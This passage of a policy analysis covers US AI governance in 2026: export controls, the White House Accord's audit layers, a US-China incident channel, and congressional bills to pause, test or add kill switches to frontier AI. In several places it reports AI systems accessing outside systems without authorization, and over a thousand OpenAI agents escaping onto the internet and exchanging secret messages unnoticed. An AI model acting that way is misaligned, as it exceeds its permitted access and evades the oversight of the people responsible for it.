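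The June order did not change that power. Its ban on mandatory licensing limits only how officials may read the section on frontier models. Under a later section, nothing in the order impairs the authority other laws give federal departments. Trump had therefore promised not to turn the new review process into a licensing system, but had not given up any power Congress had already granted.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's rules also treat sharing controlled technology with most foreign citizens inside the United States as an export. A company that sells access to its models online has customers in many countries and cannot easily tell who is using each account. That probably explains how an export restriction could take a model off the American market as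 well.

The administration could do this and still reject a freeze, because the two policies have different effects on the race with China. Withdrawing one company's models leaves its American rivals free to sell theirs and to train better ones. If Anthropic's best model were seven months ahead of the best Chinese one and OpenAI's were five months ahead, withdrawing Anthropic's would cut the American lead in available models by two months until the model returned. The lead would keep shrinking throughout a unilateral freeze.

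A China hawk could support the June withdrawal. If hackers can get past a model's guardrails, some of them may work for Beijing, and leaving the model on sale would let them use an American model as a weapon. People usually cite the race with China as a reason against restraint, but here it is a reason to withdraw a single product.

Export law is suited to controlling what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. A lab that trains a model in an American data center for its own use exports very little, so the Commerce Department could not easily use that law to stop all frontier training. A general freeze would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and House Speaker Mike Johnson was refusing to act.

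| Instrument | Who decides | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer chooses whether to take part | Nothing; the government gets early access |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Access to a particular model, for as long as the restriction lasts |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Secretary of commerce, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use of a model, for 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of 90 |

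In an October analysis, Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, noting that OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If Lawfare is right, the United States licenses AI models without a published standard. Anthropic could not look up in advance how strong its guardrails had to be, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government would have treated another company the same way. The FRONTIER Act, introduced three weeks after the two models returned, would address part of this problem by requiring a formal finding.

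### Sacks's case against asking for rules

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who shaped much of the administration's AI policy and still advises Trump, gave the most developed argument against Amodei's September plan. In posts on X reported by Garekar, he said that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, and that asking for rules instead is attempted regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to burden rivals. He also said that the wish to slow down is partly self-interested, because AI companies could owe huge sums if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

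The first claim is true of a single company. Anthropic postponed a major training run in November and needed no law to do it. But a company that slows down alone pays the whole commercial cost and removes only a small part of the danger. Suppose that five labs each have a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

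If one lab stops completely and the others continue, the chance falls only to 7.8%. If a common rule halves the danger at all five labs, it falls to 4.9% without any lab having to stop. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company could sincerely want to slow down and still ask for a rule that binds everyone.

The antitrust suit against four AI companies suggests that companies may also need permission to slow down together, despite what Sacks says. The government could protect an agreement on pace or replace it with a law, neither of which a company can do by itself.

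Sacks's advice does not fit well with the argument about China, either. If every leading American lab slowed down as he advises, the United States would lose as much of its lead as under an equally strict government rule. He can support voluntary slowdowns and still worry about the race only if he expects few companies to slow down.

The charge of regulatory capture is more serious, because established companies can afford regulation more easily than start-ups. A leading lab could ask for many costly rules in the name of safety and end up with fewer competitors. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had a great deal to gain from a secure position.

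The usual reply, made by the economist Alex Tabarrok among others, is that capture does not explain why a company would ask for a slowdown. Companies that capture a regulator normally want rules that hold back their rivals, whereas a limit on the speed of frontier development holds back the leaders most and gives companies behind them, such as Meta in September, time to catch up. Trump unintentionally supported Amodei with much the same point when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He concluded that the whole thing was a hoax. But if strong regulation would bankrupt the leading labs, they cannot be asking for it in order to get rich, so Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about the same rules.

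This reply is good but incomplete, because labs could also profit from a slowdown by spending less. Suppose two labs each spend $50 billion a year, largely to keep up with each other. If a rule makes both cut back to $40 billion and neither loses customers, each is $10 billion better off. Economists would call that collusion rather than capture, and it is close to what the antitrust plaintiffs allege. Collusion works only if outsiders cannot take advantage of the slowdown, but in September Meta and every Chinese lab were free to do so. Colluding companies would also have no reason to invite outside evaluators into their offices or let the government block their training runs, both of which Amodei proposed.

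On the evidence so far, regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the call to slow down, but it is still a good reason to check whom each proposed rule binds and who writes the standards. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on that test because its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. A rule requiring every developer to be able to recall its models would do worse, because it would shut out small companies that publish their weights.

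Sacks is probably right that liability worries the labs. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, and a company that has obeyed a federal safety rule can sometimes use that as a defense in court. A lab might therefore want rules partly for legal protection. Amodei's November proposals would remove most of that protection, since he wrote that complying with federal rules should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. According to Axios, Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too.

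The point about liability also undermines the president's position. A company fears paying for a severe cyberattack only if such an attack is a real possibility, so when Sacks calls the labs selfish, he accepts that they have something to fear. The threat of lawsuits also cannot fully replace regulation, because a company can pay no more than it owns.

### The September 29 Accord

Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on September 29. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceX and xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" because he had decided that the word "artificial" made it sound fake.

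*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised to set up. The layers had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the White House task force on AI agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists January dates for control standards and board reviews, and Reuters gives January 31 for the standards.

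| Layer | What the company promises | Date agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
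| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Reviews in January 2027 |

Large companies already oversee their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The design is sensible because each layer can catch mistakes in the one below. But financial auditors compare a company's books with accounting rules that other people wrote, and AI has no such rules yet. On the December timetable, the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for controls are due. The auditors could use that month to study the companies' systems, but until the standards exist they can confirm only that a company is following its own procedures.

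After a series of accidents, the companies also promised to make sure that their models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Trump had called the fear of rogue AI a hoax two weeks earlier, yet he put his name to a promise to prevent a mild form of it. He might answer that stopping a program from hacking is ordinary security work and has nothing to do with robots taking over the world.

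The Accord does not slow development or create any legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Companies face no stated penalty for breaking their commitments, can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the December deadlines carry no penalties either.

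The deadlines still make the Accord more useful than it was in September. Anyone can check in January whether Meta or SpaceX has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain itself to the task force, whose chairman, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. The task force formally adopted its charter only in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the Accord "nonbinding", but the administration has shown that it can take a model off the market. A company that ignored its promises under the Accord could reasonably wonder whether its next release would run into trouble over export rules, though nobody in the administration appears to have linked those rules to the Accord.

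The Accord is more open to capture than the laws Sacks opposes, if the test is who writes the rules. The six companies, which include several of the industry's largest, agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for the industry. Yet Sacks welcomed the Accord and credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility" for safety. His real objection seems to be to government power over AI companies, whoever benefits from it, which is a respectable position but different from a worry about capture.

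Amodei signed too, but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, which slightly supports his view. The Accord's outside auditors resemble the embedded evaluators he had proposed, but the companies did not promise them the same access as employees. The Accord does not include his other two steps, an agreed limit on the pace of development and terms with China.

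### Xi's visit and the incident channel

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, two weeks after the labs' leaders began calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman tried to interest both presidents in a deal on AI safety, telling *Fortune* that they could win the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Neither president showed any interest in slowing down, and many in China saw the calls for restraint as another attempt to keep their country behind. At the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

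The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes two agreements on AI, in a passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The countries established a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", with the next exchange by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

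China's account matches on both points. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together as the seventh of eight results. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The American passage contains no such promise, but the difference is small because Wang did not say what either country would do to prevent misuse.

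The accounts differ more visibly about what to call the technology. Trump said Xi appeared to like "super intelligence", and The Korea Times reported that the two leaders had agreed to use it. But the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an *International Business Times* report, quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects" the American choice of words. Trump seems to have mistaken courtesy for agreement, which is a reason to be cautious about his other claims about what Xi wants.

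A channel for incidents could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US military and retaliate. A quick message from Washington explaining what had happened and how to stop the agents could prevent that. The *International Business Times* compared the channel to the hotlines that nuclear powers use. Like those hotlines, which reduce the chance of accidental war without limiting the number of missiles, the channel could help prevent a conflict but does not limit AI.

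It also depends on Washington finding out in time. No federal AI law yet requires a lab to report an escaped agent, and even New York's 72-hour deadline is too slow for an attack that spreads in minutes. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a definition of an incident, so they could disagree about which events to report.

Trump made clear on September 26 that he did not want to go further. He said that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about" AI in their meetings. He said he would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese efforts, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

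That is a good reason not to give China American technology but a weaker reason to refuse a mutual limit, because two countries can agree to stop at their present levels without sharing any models. Inspectors would learn something about American data centers, and a hawk may think that is too much. But Trump argued against combining the two countries' work, and the people asking for a slowdown had not proposed that.

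*China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthrough in the visit. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought regular contact between officials could make the relationship more stable than the presidents' personal diplomacy alone. For AI, this regular contact may be the most useful result. Officials who run an incident channel will have to decide what counts as an incident and how much to reveal, and negotiators would face similar questions in any later agreement on inspections.

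The presidents took the same positions when they met again in November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump said he was worried about innovation.

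Xi sounded more cautious than Trump, but he did not propose a freeze. A government can keep what it considers human control over AI and still train stronger models as fast as its chips allow. China's Foreign Ministry had said that China had no plans to slow down. The claim that Beijing would refuse a mutual freeze may well be true, but the White House did not test it in 2026. Nothing in either government's account suggests that Trump ever offered to stop if China did.

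## Bills in Congress to pause, ban or test advanced AI

On September 23, 2026, the day Xi's visit to Washington began, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development in the United States without waiting for China. Two milder proposals had sponsors from both parties. One would make developers submit their strongest models to government testing, and the other would make them build in an off switch. None of the three had become law by early December.

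### What Sanders and Casar would ban

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, first tried to limit the supply of computing power. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed halting the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed a safety law. Sanders's office called this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, but labs could have kept training stronger models in existing data centers. The September bill would restrict the training itself and permanently ban superintelligence. No prominent American politician had proposed such a ban before, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

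Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had used a broader definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plans. It included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording could have outlawed products on the market, because the best models of 2026 already match skilled people at many tasks.

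The later definition is narrower but still hard to apply, because there is no agreed list of cognitive domains. Someone who counts mathematics as one domain and someone who divides it into twenty could disagree about whether a model beats people in "most" domains.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Current models still sometimes lie to users, so a strict ban on any system capable of deception would take existing products off the market, which even a freeze would not do. If the precursors only prompt closer supervision, the effect would be much milder. The sponsors' summary partly supports this milder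 reading, since it says a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown.

### How the pause would work

The pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's but ten times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty. A company could still train a model with more than twice the operations that the institute estimates were used to train DeepSeek-R1.

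The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Congress would have to fund the department, and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders. Federal agencies often take more than a year just to write a major rule. If all this took a year and Chinese developers kept their pace, even an eight-month American lead would run out four months before the pause ended.

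Companies often benefit when a regulator is slow, but under this condition they would want it to hire staff and publish rules quickly. A president who opposed regulation could not protect the companies by leaving the department unstaffed, because that would prolong the pause. But he could end the pause early by having a friendly secretary issue weak rules.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The ban on superintelligence would also remain in force. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing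 nuclear weapons.

The sponsors argue that the labs have already agreed in principle to stop. Sen. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. As quoted, none of these promises depends on what Chinese labs do. But each company could decide for itself when its systems had become too dangerous, whereas the bill would stop all of them immediately.

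### Who supported the bill

Neither the sponsors' September 3 announcement nor Roll Call's report on the bill's introduction lists any cosponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, as did Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Scholz thought the most likely result of the present course was an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

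Related measures had attracted more members. Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office lists nine House cosponsors of the data-center bill, all Democrats. Rep. Casar's office lists 17 House members who joined Casar and Delia Ramirez of Illinois in a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings with the heads of AI companies. Ro Khanna, who wants an agreement with China on inspections, also signed the letter. Four members (Jesús García, Adelita Grijalva, Jim McGovern and Rashida Tlaib) appear on both lists, so they are plausible supporters of the September bill. But signing a request for hearings commits a member to very little, and a member who opposes data centers because of electricity costs may not want to ban superintelligence.

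### Stopping before China does

The Sanders–Casar bill would make American companies stop first and then require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' earlier summary also called for export controls and coordination with allies. Such an agreement would still let the United States and China train stronger models short of superintelligence, so it would not be a mutual freeze.

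Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reason to prefer law to voluntary commitments, but it doesn't answer the objection, because someone could want a mandatory pause that begins only when China also stops.

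Sanders addressed China more directly, comparing the task to nuclear arms control. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had understood the need to negotiate with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, but the United States kept deploying those missiles in Europe during the negotiations. Gorbachev had tried stopping first in 1985, when he suspended Soviet nuclear tests. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. The comparison therefore supports an agreement that binds both countries, but not the bill's plan for one of them to stop first.

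Sanders made a better argument in his statement introducing the bill, where he said that a driver racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas. As many safety advocates also argue, no lead over China is worth a disaster. But if Chinese labs continued the same work, an American pause would delay the disaster by no more than the length of the American lead.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. Researchers could keep using smaller systems, but Castro is right that a pause would delay any benefits that depend on larger ones. How much the delay matters depends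 on how long the pause lasts, which the bill leaves open.

### Hawley and Blumenthal: testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a much narrower bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI. It would work as follows:

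1. Every developer of an advanced system would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights.
2. The department would test the system, including by trying to get around its safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks.
3. A developer that refused to take part could not release the system, and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation.
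4. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* accurately describes this as mandatory testing before a model reaches the market, but the bill does not require a model to pass. A developer that has taken part and supplied the requested information may release a system even if the tests go badly. The department could recommend ways to contain a dangerous model, but could not use this bill to keep it off the market.

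The department also could not order a company to stop training. The bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access to a system, so a company could use an untested model internally. That is a serious gap if the main worry is recursive self-improvement, because the company could use that model to build its successor without releasing either one.

The minimum fine would be $365 million a year. That is about 11% of annual AI spending for a company that spends $10 billion over three years, but less than 1% for one that spends $50 billion a year. A rich lab could therefore afford it, although courts could impose more.

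The bill could still lead to a freeze later. It would require the department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", a government takeover of the companies or their AI. It also calls for proposals on licensing and on monitoring the use of AI hardware. Congress would have to approve any such step separately. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

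Hawley is a China hawk who also supports regulating AI. A list of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) includes his proposal to separate American AI development from China's. He does not, then, see competition with China as a reason to leave American companies unregulated. His bill with Blumenthal mentions economic competitiveness as one of the things that rapidly advancing AI could put at risk. A hawk might still worry that the testing program would create another copy of a model's weights for spies to steal, but the Energy Department is a reasonable choice for the job because it has long experience with nuclear secrets.

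In September 2026, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, citing swarms of AI agents that had broken into public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill had been waiting for almost a year. Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. It had not become law by early December.

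### Lieu and Moran: an off switch

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI companies to include a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Solender reports that Lieu promoted the bill after AI company employees warned of existential risks in September.

A company could use the required switch to stop a dangerous system, perhaps even during training. But the requirement would not limit what a company may train, and the company would decide when to use the switch. Solender reports no argument about China from either sponsor. The argument about racing China gives little reason to oppose their bill, because installing a switch would hardly slow development.

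An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. Sen. Sanders's office says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A switch would not have helped during those two weeks. It would also fail against a system that had copied itself to computers outside the company's control, or one whose weights anyone could download. A law of this kind would therefore also need rules on monitoring and containment. Like the other two bills, the proposal had not become law by December.

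### Johnson and the September recess

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. According to Solender, Johnson also signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after Election Day. The House left without voting on any of these bills.

Johnson's warning applies most clearly to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop some companies' most important work for an unknown time. It is much less persuasive against an off switch, or against tests that a model does not have to pass. He could reasonably have argued that Congress should not write technical rules in a panic, though crises are also when Congress most often passes bipartisan laws. Solender notes that the Congress elected in 2020, which met after the start of the pandemic and the attack on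 the Capitol, passed major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns with votes from both parties.

Senators were meanwhile working on a compromise that might have gone further than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Many safety groups objected to overriding state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter in which it and other groups, including Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked for mandatory independent audits and binding federal standards that states could exceed. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by September 29 the talks had stalled,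 and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

### Where a bill can be blocked

A bill normally goes to a committee first, and the committee's chair can decline to schedule a vote. If the committee approves it, the Speaker can keep it off the House floor unless 218 members sign a petition to force a vote. In the Senate, the majority leader largely controls the schedule, and opponents can then demand 60 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

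One determined opponent at any of the early stages can stop a bill without voting against it. This helps explain why federal bills to regulate AI stalled even though 99 senators voted to protect state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn only had to remove a provision from a budget package already on the floor, while Sanders, Hawley and Lieu had to get new bills through every stage.

### What the November elections changed

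Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. Johnson will then lose his power to keep AI bills off the House floor, and Ted Cruz, who led the campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, where the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was pending. Democrats will set the schedule for any bills that sponsors have to reintroduce.

Senate Democrats had not settled on a leader by late November. On November 19, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, released a letter asking Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen how they would handle AI as majority leader (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted a plan for regulation on the first day, with independent evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also thought the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would go further than Amodei's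 proposal to limit the speed of self-improvement, but it isn't a freeze, because people could still develop stronger models. The letter does not mention China.

Hickenlooper also suggested a select committee on AI, and Lieu had privately proposed one in the House. Such committees can hold hearings and draw attention, but they often lack the power to send bills to the floor. Caucuses, which are informal groups of members, also lack this power. Solender reports that Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding one in September to give small AI businesses a voice in federal rules. Another bipartisan group formed in November to work on safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Caucuses may help members agree on a text, but the regular committees will still have to approve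 it.

The table shows the members' recorded positions, including those of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors.

| Members | Unilateral freeze | Mutual freeze | Mandatory testing | No new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, Casar | For, until a new department sets rules | | For | Against |
| Hawley, Blumenthal | | | For | Against |
| Lieu, Moran | | | | Against; want an off switch |
| Obernolte, Trahan | | | For outside audits of large developers | Against |
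| Hickenlooper | | | For independent evaluation | Against |
| Johnson | | | | Leans for; opposes "overly burdensome" rules |

None of these bills proposes a mutual freeze with China, although that is what most campaigners for a halt want. Congress could pass a pause that takes effect only when the president certifies that China has accepted the same limits and that inspectors can check them. Such a law would avoid the main objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, which is that American companies would stop first. It would also show Beijing that Congress supported the American offer. But a president who did not want a freeze could prevent it by not negotiating with China.

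Sen. Hickenlooper's office said Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats. If all 56 supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate, compared with 13 before the election. Hawley could be one of the four for a testing bill. A freeze would be much harder to pass because there is little sign that all the Democrats would vote for one.

Trump, who remains president until January 2029 and opposes federal limits on AI, could veto even a testing bill. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. Supporters could instead attach a testing requirement to the annual defense bill, as the sponsors of the chip bills did, so that Trump could reject it only by vetoing the whole defense bill.

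## Investors, Nvidia and money in the 2026 elections

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will include members whom AI investors and safety advocates spent heavily to elect. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. One camp wanted light regulation and a national law overriding state laws, and the other wanted stronger safeguards. Neither camp's main demand was a freeze, but many donors in the first camp had a lot to lose from one, as did Nvidia.

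### Jensen Huang's case against slowing down

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not join the industry leaders who backed slower progress in September. He told CBS News that the United States should move "as fast as we can" without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

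Huang doesn't need to claim that the risk is zero, since a small risk might be worth taking for the benefits. His claim also doesn't address Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, which would be a disaster but not the end of the world. Someone could therefore agree with Huang about 2030 and still want labs to slow down.

Weeks earlier, Huang had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible if he meant that each lab should judge for itself, as David Sacks argues. But a lab that slows down alone can lose customers.

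Huang also suggested that the alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks doubles as a sales pitch, according to *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026). He has a point, because a company that warns about its model's hacking skills also tells customers how capable it is. But the British and American government testers who examined Kimi K3 had nothing to sell, and they also found that the best American models were good at attacking a simulated network.

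Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has also made his case to President Trump, who had called the danger of AI a hoax. "You saw through all of that," Huang told him, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) describes Huang pressing Amodei in person and leading the push to rename AI "super intelligence".

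### What Nvidia stands to lose

Amodei's plan could cost Nvidia sales in two ways. Slower development would probably reduce American labs' demand for new chips, though they would still need many to run existing models. The plan would also keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. (Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, sides with Huang against a slowdown.)

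Nvidia now has much more to lose in America than in China, because its licensed sales to China are so small. But China could be worth far more to Nvidia if Washington lifted its limits on sales there, which helps explain why the company lobbies so hard over them.

It is awkward to use the race with China to defend both speed at home and chip sales to China. Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be grave has a reason to keep American labs moving, but also a reason to keep chips from Chinese labs. Hawks accept both conclusions, but Huang also wants to sell older chips abroad. He could reply that these chips won't let China catch up, or that AI is ordinary technology and a Chinese lead would be only a commercial setback. With the second reply, he would give up the premise that losing the lead would be grave, and his case against a freeze would then depend on his estimate of the risk.

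Both of Huang's positions would help Nvidia sell more chips. He could still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to look for evidence about the risk from people who don't sell chips or models.

### The investors' case

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that a computer program has no desires and so would never decide to kill anyone. He suspected large AI companies of seeking rules to protect themselves from start-ups and open models, and he considered Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk.

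The argument about human-like desires has become less convincing, because OpenAI's agents needed only a goal and an unintended way of pursuing it to attack Hugging Face. The argument about competition is strongest against rules that only a large company can meet, such as a duty to be able to recall any model. It is weaker against a freeze on the largest training runs, which few start-ups can afford anyway. The argument about China depends on the same premises whoever makes it.

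A freeze could hurt venture firms that have invested in frontier labs, because they make money when those labs grow. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the funders of Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry super PAC, as OpenAI's president and investors. Start-ups that build products on existing models would be hurt less. Some might gain, because OpenAI or Google could not release a stronger model that made their products unnecessary. How much an investor benefits from fast AI development therefore depends on which companies it has invested in.

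### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public on November 19, between Amodei's two essays on pacing. It offered about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

Buyers had known for two months that Amodei wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly, which could delay the growth they were paying for, though a cynic could say his warnings also helped the sale by advertising how powerful the company's models were. The sale probably gave Anthropic more reason to move fast, since it now has public shareholders who may lose money if a rival releases a better model first. The company still postponed its next main training run, though the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests this did little to slow it down.

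The companies' interests also conflict over China. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales but protect Anthropic by limiting its Chinese competitors' access to chips. Amodei therefore has a commercial interest in supporting the controls, just as Nvidia does in opposing them.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a $100 million network to back friendly candidates in both parties. It promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China get ahead.

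Four people supplied nearly all of the money the network has disclosed. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that compiles Federal Election Commission records, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and his partner, Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. The four donors' $75 million is 93% of the $80.8 million that the network's committees reported raising.

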